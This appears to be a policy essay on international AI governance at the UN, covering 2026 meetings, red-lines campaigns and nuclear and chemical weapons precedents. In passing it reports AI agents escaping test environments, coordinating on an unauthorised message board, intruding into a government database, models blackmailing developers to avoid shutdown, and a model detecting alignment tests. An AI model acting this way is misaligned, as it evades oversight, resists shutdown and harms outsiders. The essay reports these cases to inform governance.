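ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who attended in person, said people could "lose control of the future to AI". He told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of power grids and similar services could warn one another of new threats. He also said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

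Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, so that outsiders could learn from an attack. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American ones were more restricted. He worried most about an "asymmetry" in access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He recommended more open-source AI and warned against frightening the public with science fiction.

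Delangue's remedy conflicts with the licensing that Bengio wants, since nobody can recall an open model. But all four speakers asked for incidents to be reported more openly, so incident reporting is the most promising subject for an early agreement. It would also burden the companies less than a limit on what they build. Altman's rule about evidence would be a much heavier burden, and OpenAI could adopt it without waiting for the Security Council.

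Several governments supported international rules. Barrot wanted countries to write them together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (尚 and 谭, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI safety central to the G20 group of large economies when Britain leads it in 2027. The United States spoke against any new global governance structure, and China said countries should be free to choose their own AI technology.

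No news agency that covered the meeting reported a resolution or a joint statement. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank on conflict, as saying that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

Leaders also discussed AI outside the Council that week. According to UN News, 135 leaders raised concerns about it during the Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017. The count comes from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology. It is a good measure of attention but not of agreement, because it includes both leaders worried about killer drones and leaders worried about missing out on AI's benefits.

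### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres tried to turn this attention into a negotiation before his term ended. On 23 November he and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. 谭 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, that more than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and campaign groups took part. The summit was not a meeting of any UN organ. The hosts planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses off the programme, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

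At the end, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not afford to implement them. He wanted member states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), and asked for greater openness about serious incidents and near misses.

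Three days earlier, Gill had described the plan as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation. That makes it easier to accept but hard to reconcile with the promise of independent oversight. If each country does its own evaluations, most will have nobody qualified to do them. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. If an international body does the evaluations, it will need access to the models, and the developers' governments would have to agree.

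The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the ability of poorer countries to build and manage AI. Participants proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs, so that every country would have at least a basic amount of computing power. The Call is not binding and, despite its title, is largely about access to AI. Many of the governments the UN wants to involve care at least as much about getting AI as about restraining it.

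Mottley said a laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should buy a model only if it could cut the model off in an emergency. A small country could put that condition in a contract without waiting for a UN agreement, though a developer might give up the sale rather than accept it.

Two declarations from outside the UN also came up in Bridgetown. One is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. Finland's transport and communications ministry said the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. The other is the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state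 and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and he wants companies to accept its principles before they can sell in a country's market. The 32 states that signed the Finnish and Norwegian text are about a sixth of the UN's membership. They could easily propose it as a General Assembly resolution, but it would need far more support to pass.

### What governments have yet to decide

AI is already on the UN's agenda, so a campaign only to have it discussed there would ask for something that is already happening. Governments have not decided whether to negotiate the framework Guterres asked for, or in which forum. They have not agreed on a definition of an AI incident, and they have no duty to report incidents to one another. They have not named anyone to evaluate frontier models for the UN, or agreed on anything that developers must never build.

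A government could start on any of this without a new agenda item. Oweke notes that member states can introduce General Assembly resolutions on AI at any time, and the United States introduced its 2024 resolution under an existing item on following up UN conferences.

The next dates are these:

| Date | Event | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A new Secretary-General takes office | He or she can press for the framework or let it drop |
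| 2027, New York | Second Global Dialogue, alongside a UN forum on science and technology | The Panel presents its next annual report |
| September 2027 to September 2028 | The Assembly's 82nd session, which is due to review the Global Digital Compact | Governments could change the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| 23 November 2027 | End of the year that Guterres gave governments | They will have a framework or not; there is no penalty for missing the date |
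| February 2029 | The first Panel members' terms end | The Assembly appoints a new panel |

Oweke regards the review as the only scheduled chance to give the two bodies "more teeth", and expects little to change at the UN before then. The review could come as late as the summer of 2028, so if governments kept to Guterres's timetable, they would have to decide who provides the framework's independent oversight before settling whether the Panel could do it.

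## Why should AI risk be on the UN agenda, and what are the objections?

Supporters of UN involvement argue that AI accidents cross borders, that rival states find it hard to slow down alone, that countries without frontier developers bear risks they did not choose, and that no other organisation includes nearly every state. Most critics accept that governments should discuss AI at the UN, but doubt that the UN could regulate it.

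### Harm without borders or consent

The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website accessed a database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can regulate what OpenAI sells to Australians, but it has no inspectors in the company's laboratories in California. Other governments would be in the same position after a worse accident. If someone used a model to make a contagious virus, the outbreak could reach countries where nobody had used the model.

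Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so their regulators cannot inspect one. In July, UN Secretary-General Guterres described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). At the Bridgetown summit in November, he said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

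The argument from consent is a good reason to consult countries without AI developers, to warn them of accidents and perhaps to compensate them. It is a weaker reason to let them decide how fast a company in another country may develop AI, because they also get benefits they did not pay for, such as any medicines that AI helps to discover.

Only the UN could easily consult every country, since 118 countries belonged to none of the non-UN AI initiatives that its AI Advisory Body examined. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the July Global Dialogue as the first AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies and researchers, although only 163 countries sent delegations.

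### Why rivals find it hard to slow down alone

Guterres told the Security Council in September that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). A simple game shows why states might race even if all would prefer not to. Suppose two states with leading developers each choose whether to pace AI development or race ahead. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. State A's result comes first in each cell.

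| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains one point by racing, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement with inspections could change the result. If inspectors detect a racing state with probability *p*, and the state then loses *c* as a penalty, racing lowers its expected payoff by *pc*. A then expects 4 − *pc* from racing if B paces and 2 − *pc* if B races, while pacing still gives A 3 or 1. Pacing is the better choice in both cases when *pc* is greater than 1.

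The penalty has to be greater than 2 if inspectors would catch half of all violations, and greater than 10 if they would catch only a tenth. A penalty of 10 is more than twice what a successful racer could win. Few governments would believe a threat that large, so harsh penalties can't easily make up for weak detection. False alarms raise the required penalty further. If inspectors wrongly accuse a pacing state with probability *f*, it expects to lose *fc*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*)*c* > 1. With a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the penalty has to exceed about 3.3 instead of 2.

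Suppose mutual pacing is worth 5 to each state instead of 3, perhaps because both expect the extra time to make AI much safer. With no inspections or penalties, A would rather pace if B paces (5 against 4) and race if B races (2 against 1). If A thinks B will pace with probability *q*, pacing is worth 1 + 4*q* to A and racing is worth 2 + 2*q*. A should therefore pace if it thinks B is more likely than not to pace, so trust alone could be enough to stop the race. Even a weak agreement would reduce the trust needed. If *pc* were 0.5, too low to stop the race in the original game, A should pace if it is more than 25% confident that B will.

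What governments believe about the danger largely determines which set of numbers is more realistic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes that a race is inevitable and argues that the United States could lose one, provoke a war, or see AI itself win. A government that took the last possibility seriously would have much less reason to race alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will still see its choice as the original dilemma.

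The UN's task would be different in the two cases. In the original dilemma, somebody has to detect racing, which is partly a technical problem, and punish it, which is a political one. The Security Council cannot punish a permanent member that vetoes the decision, so the penalty would have to come from elsewhere, such as a rival's restrictions on trade in chips. If mutual pacing is worth 5, the UN could do a lot without punishing anyone. The Scientific Panel could help governments reach a shared view of the danger. Regular reports of incidents and safety measures could give each state reason to believe the other was pacing, but only if governments trusted the reports.

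Among other simplifications, the model has states choose only once, when in fact they can choose again. Suppose they choose every year, and each goes back to racing for good once it sees the other race. A state that breaks the agreement then gets 4 once and 2 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. Even with no penalty, a state does better to keep pacing if it values each year more than half as much as the year before. But this reasoning fails if a one-year lead would be decisive, as many people in both countries fear.

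The two states in the model are also equally strong, whereas a real agreement to pace would probably help whichever country was behind. Each state makes one decision, though in practice a government might want to pace while its companies raced. The other 191 UN members are not in the table. They would share the damage from a bad race but have no move to make, so the two states could reach a bargain that suited them both but left everyone else exposed.

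### The report on artificial general intelligence

The most ambitious plan for the UN came from an expert panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, called for the panel at a 2024 meeting in Seoul. The former presidents thought earlier UN work had concentrated on narrower AI, and they asked for a framework the Assembly could consider. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) reproduces the panel's mandate and much of its report.

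Jerome Glenn, who runs the futures research group the Millennium Project, chaired the nine-member panel. Its other members included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue and Yoshua Bengio. The panel delivered its report in April 2025 and published it on 28 May.

It warned of six outcomes if governments did nothing: an irreversible loss of human control, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, extreme concentration of power, threats to human existence, and the loss of AGI's benefits. It made five proposals:

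- The General Assembly would hold a special session on AGI to consider the other four proposals.
- A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and give member states early warnings.
- An international system would identify the best safety practices and certify that AGI systems were secure, under control and not deceptive.
- A framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves details to later protocols, would define levels of risk. The response would range from technical standards and licensing to joint research facilities for the riskiest systems, and there would be red lines that developers could not cross.
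- A study would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency, perhaps something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The NDTV headline *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* makes the report sound more official than it was. Former Assembly presidents have experience and contacts, but they cannot speak for the Assembly or make commitments for any government.

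The special session is the easiest proposal to carry out, because it needs only a majority, or 97 of the 193 members. By late November, 32 states had signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration on controlling frontier models, so even if they all supported a session, it would need 65 more.

Certification would be much harder because nobody can yet reliably prove that a highly capable model is not deceptive. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a presentation to the former presidents, Glenn (2026) cites a finding that one of Anthropic's models often detected when researchers were testing its alignment. A model that can detect a test may behave well only during the test, so a certificate could give governments false confidence. It would be safer to start by certifying a company's security and procedures.

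Another difficulty is the focus on AGI. The panel's mandate was to concentrate on AGI "that has not yet been achieved", although, according to the same document, experts had no universally accepted definition of it. By May 2026 Glenn was telling the former presidents that some people thought early AGI had already arrived. A treaty that applied only to AGI could lead to years of argument about which models it covered. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face caused trouble regardless of whether they counted as AGI. A convention would probably work better if it named particular abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission.

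Follow-up has been slow. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced that the panel had formally submitted the report to the Assembly's president. Glenn (2025), in *Mini Trip Report*, describes talks that September with members of the Council of Presidents about carrying it out. In May 2026, Glenn's presentation still listed a special session under "For Discussion". It also listed a draft treaty that José Villalobos, another panel member, was leading at the Future of Life Institute, and a plan for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global organisation of parliaments, to write a model law on licensing AGI.

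The presentation also quotes Bengio, who regretted that the UN's Scientific Panel had no working group on AGI and said most members were much more worried about current harms, inequality and human rights. Both academics and members with industry ties resisted discussing loss of control, which they considered too hypothetical. But by September the panel had published a brief on the risks of misaligned AI agents, which described how OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The accident probably did more than the AGI report to change what the panel was willing to discuss.

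### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is narrower. It asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both nonprofits, manage the campaign.

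More than 200 prominent people signed the call for AI red lines at its launch, and by July 2026 more than 300 had signed, along with over 90 organisations. The signatories include 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. They also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Support from both the US and Chinese AI industries makes it harder to dismiss red lines as one country's attempt to hold back the other, although none of the signatories can commit a government.

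The organisers have not endorsed any particular red lines. Their examples of uses to forbid include mass surveillance, killing people without meaningful human control, and giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Their examples of behaviours to forbid include self-replicating without human authorisation and helping to make weapons of mass destruction. They also suggest banning any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it.

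Leaving the list of red lines open made it easier to collect signatures, but it postponed the harder task of deciding what to prohibit. The organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and the American and Chinese presidents did agree in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. They had to give up little, since neither wanted to hand over the decision to use those weapons. But a ban on systems that nobody could shut down might require a company to abandon a valuable model because of a test result that its engineers disputed.

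Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, suggested a line of this kind when he called for international red lines in September 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he described AI as "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. More than one laboratory has published evaluations in which models did something similar to the blackmail he described. Taken literally, his standard would rule out several existing models. A practical rule, like the FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident, would have to separate a staged test from a real escape.

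The campaign planned for governments to endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, then define them more clearly at the Global Dialogue in July. By December, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would announce them. The organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and worked with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six concerns came up at each workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This consistency is encouraging, although people who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely than most to favour them.

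With less than four weeks until the deadline, governments have not reached the agreement. GDN Online reported when the Global Dialogue opened that it was never meant to produce a treaty. The closest thing to the planned announcement is the Finnish and Norwegian declaration that AI must stay under human control. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries adopted the declaration in September. Ten more countries have joined since. The deadline was probably unrealistic, but it gave the campaign's supporters in government a date to work towards.

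### Is the UN too slow, or too weak?

Governments promised a panel and a dialogue in September 2024, and the first Dialogue met almost two years later, in July 2026. A developer can release several generations of models in that time. The UN can discuss events much faster. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, and by late September the Scientific Panel had analysed it and the Security Council had met on the risks. Most of the delay comes from negotiating texts. A UN agreement would therefore stay useful for longer if it set lasting duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and let a technical body revise the details.

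The UN also has much less expertise than AI companies. Recruiting more experts would help it advise governments, especially those with few specialists of their own, but it still could not inspect models without a right of access.

The Security Council veto is a serious obstacle to binding rules, although people sometimes exaggerate how much would change without it. A rule on frontier models would achieve little if the United States or China refused to follow it, whichever organisation adopted it. The veto is a bigger problem when those two agree, because Russia, France or Britain could still block a resolution. An agreement between the two leading AI powers should therefore not depend on the Council's approval.

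Another worry is that the UN would take on so many subjects that it would neglect catastrophic risk. Bengio's complaint about the Scientific Panel and the Bridgetown summit's final call, which was largely about access to AI, both support this. But poorer countries are unlikely to spend much time on the dangers of a technology they cannot get. Access could also be part of a bargain in which countries received computing power and accepted safety rules for using it. Governments might fund the access and forget the rules, so an agreement should tie the two together.

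Weak UN rules might also do harm by making governments think they had dealt with the problem. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September speeches but said the situation required "practical solutions". He wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm, and bar from its market those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wants a halt to AI that improves itself. A country could pass such laws without waiting for the UN.

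This is a good reason not to let UN talks delay national laws. But national laws would leave gaps. A country can put pressure on a company by excluding it from its market, but that does not stop an unreleased model from reaching computers in that country, and a small market may not matter to the company. The UN could reduce the danger of false reassurance by treating its rules as a minimum and publishing which countries have put them into law.

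### Existing agencies and smaller forums

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil, a technology policy analyst at a Washington think tank, opposes a single global AI agency but still wants the UN involved. He argues that autonomous weapons, surveillance and economic development are too different for one organisation to handle well. He would have existing UN agencies deal with AI in their own fields, mostly through voluntary frameworks. For example, the International Telecommunication Union could do more on technical standards, and other agencies could advise developing countries on how to assess risks.

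Nabil also thinks the comparison with nuclear energy is misleading. Governments dominate nuclear technology, which depends on rare materials and secret knowledge. Private companies lead in AI, and the knowledge is easier to get. Governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but experts still argue about AI's long-term risks. He points to the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, which was not binding. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained.

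His description of AI fits ordinary software better than frontier models, which require huge data centres full of specialised chips to train. It does fit a frontier model once someone has published its parameters. The vote on autonomous weapons is also less discouraging than he suggests. Since 164 states supported the resolution, the vote is better evidence that a few powerful states can stay outside a broad consensus than that no consensus exists.

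Using existing agencies works best for dangers they already handle. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has its own treaty and works closely with the UN, began listing ways to misuse AI for chemical weapons in a March 2026 report. No agency has comparable responsibility for loss of control over AI, so dividing the work by subject could leave out the risk that most worries many supporters of UN action. Nabil accepts that new institutions may eventually be necessary. For now, a small office could collect reports and pass each to the right agency, which would fill part of the gap without creating the all-purpose agency he opposes.

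Forums smaller than the UN can move faster because their members have more in common. The G7, seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has had AI principles since 2019. Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Several institutes can test frontier models themselves, which no UN body can do. These forums are better places than the General Assembly to work out how to test models.

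China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD and was not a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, so an agreement in any of them to pace development would bind at most one side of the race between the United States and China. The G20 includes both countries, but it works by consensus, so either can block a decision. It also leaves out most countries without a frontier AI developer.

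These forums can work alongside the UN. For example, the safety institutes could agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, and the General Assembly could then recommend the method to countries that had no part in writing it. Those countries might reasonably object to being left out, so the institutes should consult them before settling on a method.

### Discussion or regulation?

The UN could discuss AI risk without regulating AI, and the main arguments for UN involvement don't require it to approve models. Because AI can cause harm across borders, governments have a strong reason to warn one another. They could agree to do that without settling whether AI might one day escape human control, since an Australian official needs to know about an intruder in a government database either way. The argument from consent supports giving every country a hearing.

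The race argument supports binding limits, but it justifies a smaller role for the UN than supporters often assume. If two states are racing, only those two have to agree, and a direct agreement would be quicker to negotiate than one through the UN. Donald Trump told the Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). UN regulation of American developers is therefore very unlikely while he is president, but the UN can still collect evidence and other governments can still discuss it.

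Near-universal membership would matter more for regulation later. Few countries now have the data centres to train a frontier model, so a company that disliked an agreement among them would have few other places to train. As models of a given ability take less computing to train, more countries could host the work, and the organisers of the red lines call worry that companies would move to whichever had the weakest rules. An agreement could therefore start with the countries that have frontier developers and open to the rest through the UN. Those other countries should be able to comment before the first ones sign, because two rivals negotiating limits on each other might overlook the need to protect third countries. For example, they might not think to require a warning to a third country when an escaped AI agent has entered its computers.

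## Which existing international bodies could serve as a model?

Governments have created inspectorates for nuclear material and chemical weapons, an organisation that audits aviation regulators, and a panel that assesses climate science. Most proposals for an international AI body borrow from at least one of these. The inspectorates have been better at finding violations than at stopping them, and most took many years to build.

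### Seven functions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four institutions that governments could set up. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos, covers 49 proposals and sorts them by seven functions. The two schemes fit together like this:

| Function | Institution in Ho and colleagues | Existing example |
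|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Build political agreement | None | G7, G20 |
| Coordinate regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforce standards or restrictions | The same organization, if it monitors compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Respond to emergencies | None | Financial Stability Board |
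| Do joint research | AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Share benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries |

The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue now cover the first two functions. Joint research and benefit-sharing could support oversight but are not forms of it. For example, Ho and colleagues suggest rewarding countries that accept strict rules with access to safe AI. They also warn that sharing powerful general-purpose models could spread dangerous abilities, and that a joint safety laboratory might draw researchers away from the companies that need them.

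Later work focuses less on finding one ideal institution. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping bodies. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* divides the subject into seven building blocks, including red lines, emergency response and compliance mechanisms, and the choice of institution is only one of them. This change is sensible because the main precedents differ a lot in what they can do and how long they took to set up.

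| Body or treaty | Members | Main powers | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | About 180 | Inspects nuclear material | Proposed 1953, opened 1957, first inspection rules 1961 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 195 | Assesses published research | Founded 1988, first report 1990 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | 193 | Sets standards, audits national regulators | Treaty signed 1944, in force 1947, compulsory audits 1999 |
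| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Inspects weapons sites and chemical plants | Formal talks from 1980, inspections from 1997 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost 190 | None of its own | Proposed 1968, in force 1975 |
| Montreal Protocol | 198 | Limits ozone-damaging chemicals and trade in them | Talks from 1986, in force 1989 |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting the most dangerous parts of nuclear technology under an international authority. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to a new UN commission. The authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to processing plants, and would license and inspect other nuclear activities. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs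 only once the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on controls, and it refused to give up its veto. In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan then failed in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Historians give several reasons for the failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. In another, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

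That last reason applies most directly to AI. If a deal lets the leading country keep its advantage while its rivals open their laboratories, the rivals will probably refuse it. Amodei's plan has this weakness because he wants democracies to protect their lead before they negotiate with authoritarian governments. He could reply that a rival with no prospect of catching up has more reason to make a deal, but the Soviet Union was behind in 1946 and chose to catch up. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other.

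The plan also shows that governments will briefly consider extreme ideas after a shock. Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951 great powers seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The accidents of summer 2026 were far smaller than the bombing of Hiroshima, so governments may be less open to radical proposals on AI.

### The nuclear inspectorate

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology for purposes such as electricity and medicine, and it checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

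The International Atomic Energy Agency's checks, called safeguards, are a form of accounting. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board of 35 governments can report it to the Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone.

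The agency acquired these powers slowly. Its first rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a weapons programme at sites it had not declared. In 1997 the agency adopted an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that sign it. The Institute for Law & AI notes the objection that AI is moving too fast for an agency that needs forty years to mature.

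North Korea is the clearest example of what the agency can and cannot do. In 1992 its inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until fourteen years later, in 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. In terms of the two-state race described earlier, the chance of detection was high but the penalty was too small.

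Several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's working methods could suit an AI body. The agency reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so the leading states have a say and the list can change as others catch up. Since the 1990s it has also accepted secret intelligence from governments about suspected cheating, which it shares with only a few people and checks against its own evidence. An AI inspectorate would need similar limits on access to information, because governments would worry that inspectors might pass a company's methods to its competitors.

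But the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five countries that already had nuclear weapons from compulsory inspection. An AI agreement would have to require inspections in the countries with the most advanced developers, because those countries need them most. The United States and the Soviet Union could fairly easily agree to inspections of other countries. It would be much harder for the United States and China to accept inspectors themselves.

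The IAEA also offers a much faster precedent, a treaty requiring governments to tell one another about nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. The treaty was in force by the end of October. A similar treaty for AI would have required the US government to warn Australia that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website, provided OpenAI had told the US government. A domestic duty to report incidents would therefore have to come before such a treaty or alongside it.

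### Is AI anything like nuclear technology?

In spring 2023 Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Critics raised Ryan Nabil's objection, that private companies and not governments lead AI development, and at least three others:

- Anyone can copy a model's parameters, whereas making plutonium takes a reactor and a processing plant.
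- AI changes within months, and nobody knows which abilities will come next.
- Billions of people and businesses use AI for ordinary purposes, so a rule about AI in general would affect most of the economy.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, gives the fullest reply to these critics in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). He argues that the nuclear comparison works for training a frontier model even if it fails for the finished product. He expects the largest training run of 2030 to need about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. The AI chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each type of sensitive equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

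His argument largely answers the points about private companies and civilian use. An inspectorate could watch five or ten companies and leave everyone else alone, and nuclear inspectors already visit privately owned power plants. But it doesn't solve the problem of copying. Belfield accepts that his plan would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that only five companies could afford to train in 2026 might cost a hundredth as much in 2030.

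*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) focuses on what happens after someone publishes a model. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Nuclear inspectors face no comparable problem, but he still wants an institution with a role similar to the IAEA's. It would work through the chips that run models as well as those that train them. He also warns that simply restricting access could push users towards unmonitored systems, and that poorer countries depend on open models because they can't train their own.

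Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that people can learn from nuclear history even where AI is unlike nuclear technology, because it is useful to discover why a policy would fail for AI. That is right, but it is a reason to study the IAEA, not necessarily to copy it. The analogy is strongest for a few very large training runs and weak for models already public. An AI inspectorate would therefore do the most good before a model is released, while it exists in only one or two places.

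### Chemical weapons and biological weapons

The chemical and biological weapons treaties are useful to compare because both ban weapons whose ingredients have many peaceful uses, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague watched governments destroy every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. The inspectors also routinely visit privately owned chemical plants. Any member can demand an inspection of another at short notice, but none ever has, perhaps because a government would be embarrassed if it accused a rival and the inspectors found nothing.

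The chemical treaty has failed at times too. Syria joined in 2013. Four years later, investigators from the UN and the chemical weapons organisation concluded that its government had used the nerve agent sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed a renewal of the investigators' mandate.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries were suspicious but had no right to investigate. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

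Governments spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The argument was serious because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a small sample of a germ can be grown into a large supply within days.

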